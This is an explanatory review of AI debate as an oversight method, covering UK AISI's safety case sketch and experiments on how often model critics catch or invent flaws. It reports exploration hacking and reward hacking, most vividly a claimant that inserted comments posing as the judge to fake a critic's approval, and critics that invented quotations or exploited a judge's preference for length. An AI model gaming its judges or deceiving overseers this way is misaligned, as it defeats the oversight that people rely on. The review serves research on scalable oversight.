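A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI sketched one in 2025 for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent would work for about 12 hours in an offline data centre, send back something like a research paper, and start afresh after a reset. The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
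2. When they play those strategies, the agent gives wrong answers at most a small, known fraction of the time.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate that low while the company uses the agent.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot do unacceptable harm in this setting.

A theorem about a debate protocol mainly supports the second claim. UK AISI planned to use prover-estimator debate, which its inventors had not yet published. The theorem is supposed to show that a debate along one branch gives nearly the same answer as a judge who considered every possible argument. It cannot show that such a judge would be right, because people may share a bias that argument cannot remove.

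UK AISI worries about exploration hacking, in which a system avoids certain successful strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them. A critic doing this might hold back a good objection even though the rules would reward it for speaking, so its silence would not be reliable evidence that there is no flaw. UK AISI has some ideas for detecting exploration hacking but no reliable method.

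The fourth claim is necessary because errors can be rare and still fall where they do the most damage. UK AISI assumes the worst about each error and tries to choose a setting in which serious harm would require many errors. Before anyone used a paper from the agent, a version of the system trained as a checker would debate the paper several times, and the company would discard the paper unless it passed every time. Even a correct verdict does not determine which true claims the debaters tell the judge, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

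UK AISI says that the overall argument is not very strong with current techniques. Its diagram has an empty box where evidence that the agent's arguments would be stable should go. If they are unstable, UK AISI expects prover-estimator debate to remain safe, because the system would return no answer to the questions where this happens. But a company that got no answer to most of its research questions would have a strong incentive to use a less cautious system.

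## What experiments with AI debaters and critics show

The more flaws a critic would have exposed, the more a judge should conclude from its silence. Researchers have begun to measure how many flaws language models expose when they act as critics. Most of these experiments use mathematics, programming and logic problems, because researchers can check the answers themselves and count what the critics missed.

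### How often critics find real flaws

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the same model played claimant and critic. The claimant proposed an answer to a problem, the critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The problems were nearly 1,000 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test that requires working out a visual rule from a few examples. In the programming debates, the instructions said both sides could win if the answer was right, so the critic had no reason to object to a correct answer.

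The published counts give these rates:

| Claimant and critic | Answers that were wrong | Wrong answers the critic rejected | Right answers the critic rejected | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (puzzles) | 38% | 78% | 1% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 (puzzles) | 39% | 49% | 3% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | 26% | 73% | 5% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 35% | 63% | 16% | 19% |
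| gpt-oss-120B (code) | 32% | 47% | 4% | 21% |

When the Gemini critic agreed with an answer, the chance that the answer was wrong fell from 38% to 12%. When the Opus critic agreed, it fell only from 39% to 26%, because that critic missed half of the wrong answers. The critics had to examine each answer and state a view, so silence from a critic that may not have looked would presumably be weaker evidence that the answer is right. The puzzle figures rest on fewer than 50 wrong answers per model, and newer models have since replaced all five.

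In other experiments, a critic's acceptance of an answer was sometimes no evidence that the answer was correct. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) had one model question another about its answers to very hard exam questions. Answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. Yet the questioning model rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model had been told to defend. A critic's success at catching planted errors may therefore be a poor guide to how well it catches honest mistakes.

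A critic can also recognise a flaw without getting the judge to see it. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that models could detect some flaws that they did not put into words. They also found, according to Elasky and colleagues, that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise. Progress in AI therefore does not necessarily raise the share of flaws that critics expose.

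In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) later found a similar gap when they trained critics on mathematics problems with known answers. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but those rewarded for convincing a weaker judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change. The detection rate in the formula for a critic's silence counts only flaws that the critic can show the judge, so a test of whether a model recognises errors will overstate that rate.

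### How often critics invent flaws

The critics in the table rejected 1% to 3% of the right answers to puzzles, but 4% to 16% of the correct programs. Elasky and colleagues suggest that an invented objection to a puzzle answer is hard to reconcile with the worked examples, whereas a false account of how a program runs can look plausible to a judge that cannot run it. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a step that updated a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the claimant pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the trace without it.

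McAleese and colleagues reported in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024) that model-written critiques helped people find bugs in code, but that the critics also invented some.

False objections mainly weaken objections as evidence that an answer is wrong. When the Gemini critic objected, there was a 97% chance that the answer was wrong, compared with 67% for the Qwen3.5-35B critic. False objections have less effect on silence as evidence that an answer is right. If the Qwen3.5-35B critic had caught the same wrong answers without rejecting any right ones, 17% of the answers it accepted would have been wrong instead of 19%.

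False and true objections can also appear in the same critique. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used critics that could not reason privately before writing. They often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had become suspicious.

### Training a critic to win

In the original proposal for AI debate, both debaters learn by competing with each other. Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, published in August 2026, tested whether such training prevents reward hacking. Reward hacking happens when a system learns to exploit mistakes in how its work is scored, so its score rises while its work gets worse.

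Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The model learned to play both the claimant and the critic. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems by itself and did not change during training. For each solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The claimant's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

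The researchers compared this with training in which the judge saw only the claimant's solution and with training that rewarded correct answers directly. The last method shows roughly the best result they could expect, but it needs an answer key.

| Source of the claimant's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
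| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first method and the last, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the claimant's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training. This matters because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

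The paper puts the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledges that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The calculation also pools only three training runs without a critic and four with one.

Without a critic, the claimant learned to add comments posing as the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The claimant had in effect learned to fake a critic's silence. In one solution, it wrote that the nonexistent critic could find no flaws, and the judge accepted the answer even though it was wrong.

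When there was a real critic, it often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward whenever the judge rejected one, so it had no incentive to concede. Some of its later objections identified steps that the claimant really had skipped, while others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

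A judge learns little from the mere fact that such a critic objects. Suppose a quarter of answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 95% of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones. An objection then raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 25% to only 26%, so the judge has to examine what the critic says.

That is difficult if the critic has learned what sways the judge. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers restored the balance by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think training a critic without such restrictions will probably teach it to exploit the judge. But a limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake, especially when it is responding to a long argument.

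The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the claimant had misread the problem. Allowing the claimant to reply brought accuracy close to what the standard judge had achieved without a reply, although the claimant's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

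In another test, the researchers told the claimant to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. During training it soon stopped doing this, presumably because it could win more easily by solving the problem. When they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training, but the claimant's accuracy still improved. A training method can therefore produce better answers even when the debates are an unreliable guide to which answers are right.

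It is less clear whether critics need training. Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and favouring those that did best with the judge. On a set of programming problems, favouring the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Favouring the most damaging critiques made no significant further difference. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that a critic that did not train alongside the claimant was no better than no critic.

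The results may disagree because the methods differ. Arcadia Alignment selected among existing answers to 28 problems, so its claimants could not learn a trick on one problem and reuse it on the next, as the claimant that posed as the judge did. An untrained critic might cope with claimants that cannot learn this way but not with one that can.

### How often critics and claimants make the same mistakes

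A critic catches fewer of a claimant's errors when the two tend to make the same mistakes, even if the critic's overall accuracy is unchanged. Suppose each gets 20% of questions wrong, and the critic exposes every wrong answer except those it would have got wrong too. If their mistakes are independent, the critic catches 80% of the claimant's errors, and when it stays silent, the chance that the claimant is wrong falls from 20% to about 5%. If the critic shares 70% of the claimant's mistakes, it catches only 30% of them, and the chance falls only to about 15%.

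Elasky and colleagues found signs of such overlap when they looked at why critics accepted wrong answers. In 85% to 100% of the cases reviewed, the critic had adopted the claimant's framing of the problem, for example by checking a puzzle answer against the claimant's rule instead of testing the rule itself. The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model did the reviewing and no human has checked a sample of its labels. The critic was also always the same model as the claimant, so the results cannot show how much a different model would have caught.

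Using a different model may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, did so on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly known connection. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that such similarity undermines oversight by AI judges and critics.

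Later measurements support this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a legal question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A lone correct model is outvoted, but a debate needs only one critic that can show the judge the flaw. A varied panel of critics could therefore be more useful than the vote suggests, provided the judge can tell the correct objection from the false ones.

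In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models made forecasts on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they share no flaw in their reasoning.

These studies measured the answers that models gave, but a model that cannot solve a problem may still notice a mistake in someone else's solution. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems correctly classified 76% to 91% of answers as right or wrong. Part of the difference arises because guessing is more likely to succeed on a question with only two options. Still, shared wrong answers probably overstate how many flaws a critic and claimant would both miss.

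### What judges do with a critic's view

A good critic helps only if the judge responds sensibly to it. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser defends its answer without a critic.

| Claimant and critic | Judge's errors with a single adviser | Judge's errors with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.2% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 30.3% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19.5% | 12.1% |
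| Qwen3.5-35B | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 18.1% | 16.9% |

In the first three rows, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what it was told. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often didn't check. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had checked for itself in 82% of cases with a single adviser, but in only 31% with a critic.

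In one of that judge's mistakes, the critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The judges that did check tended to end up about as accurate as their critics, so they may have missed some wrong answers because their critics did. The Opus judge's critic missed half of all wrong answers. The judge wrongly accepted an answer on 16% of the puzzles when it saw only the answer, and on 19% after it also saw the critic's opening statement. The critic still helped a great deal overall, because the share of puzzles on which the judge rejected a right answer fell from 21% to less than 1%.

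Argument after the critic's first statement made little difference to the verdict. In the first three rows, the judge reached the same verdict on at least 94% of problems whether it saw the whole debate or only the answer and that first statement.

Earlier experiments often gave the judge less information than the debaters. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a typical design, in which debaters argue about a short story that the judge has not read. The debaters can quote from the story. The judge can trust that these quotations are real, so they are verifiable evidence, unlike the invented quotations in the mathematics debates.

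*Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported gains when the judge could not see the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found weaker and more mixed effects when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

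Zhang and colleagues report that in all three studies, judges were less accurate with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with a debate. This comparison understates how accurate judges could be with a single adviser, since an adviser free to choose its answer would less often argue for one it thought was wrong. Also in 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that training debaters made judges more accurate, which earlier attempts had failed to do. The August 2026 experiment went further by training the claimant to produce its own solutions to problems it could not already solve reliably.

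Researchers have barely tested the newer debate rules in experiments. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on a version of prover-estimator debate and report misaligned incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory. The other experiments described here used simpler formats and mostly short problems, so they provide little evidence about long arguments in which neither side can find the mistake.

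Researchers also do not seem to have tested whether judges give a critic's silence the weight that its detection rate justifies. They could tell a judge that one critic exposes 80% of flaws and another only 20%, then compare the judge's estimates when each says nothing. If half of all answers were wrong and neither critic ever raised a false objection, the first critic's silence should lower the judge's estimate of an error to 17%, and the second's to 44%. A judge that gave similar estimates for both would be treating silence as a concession without accounting for how likely the critic was to find a flaw.
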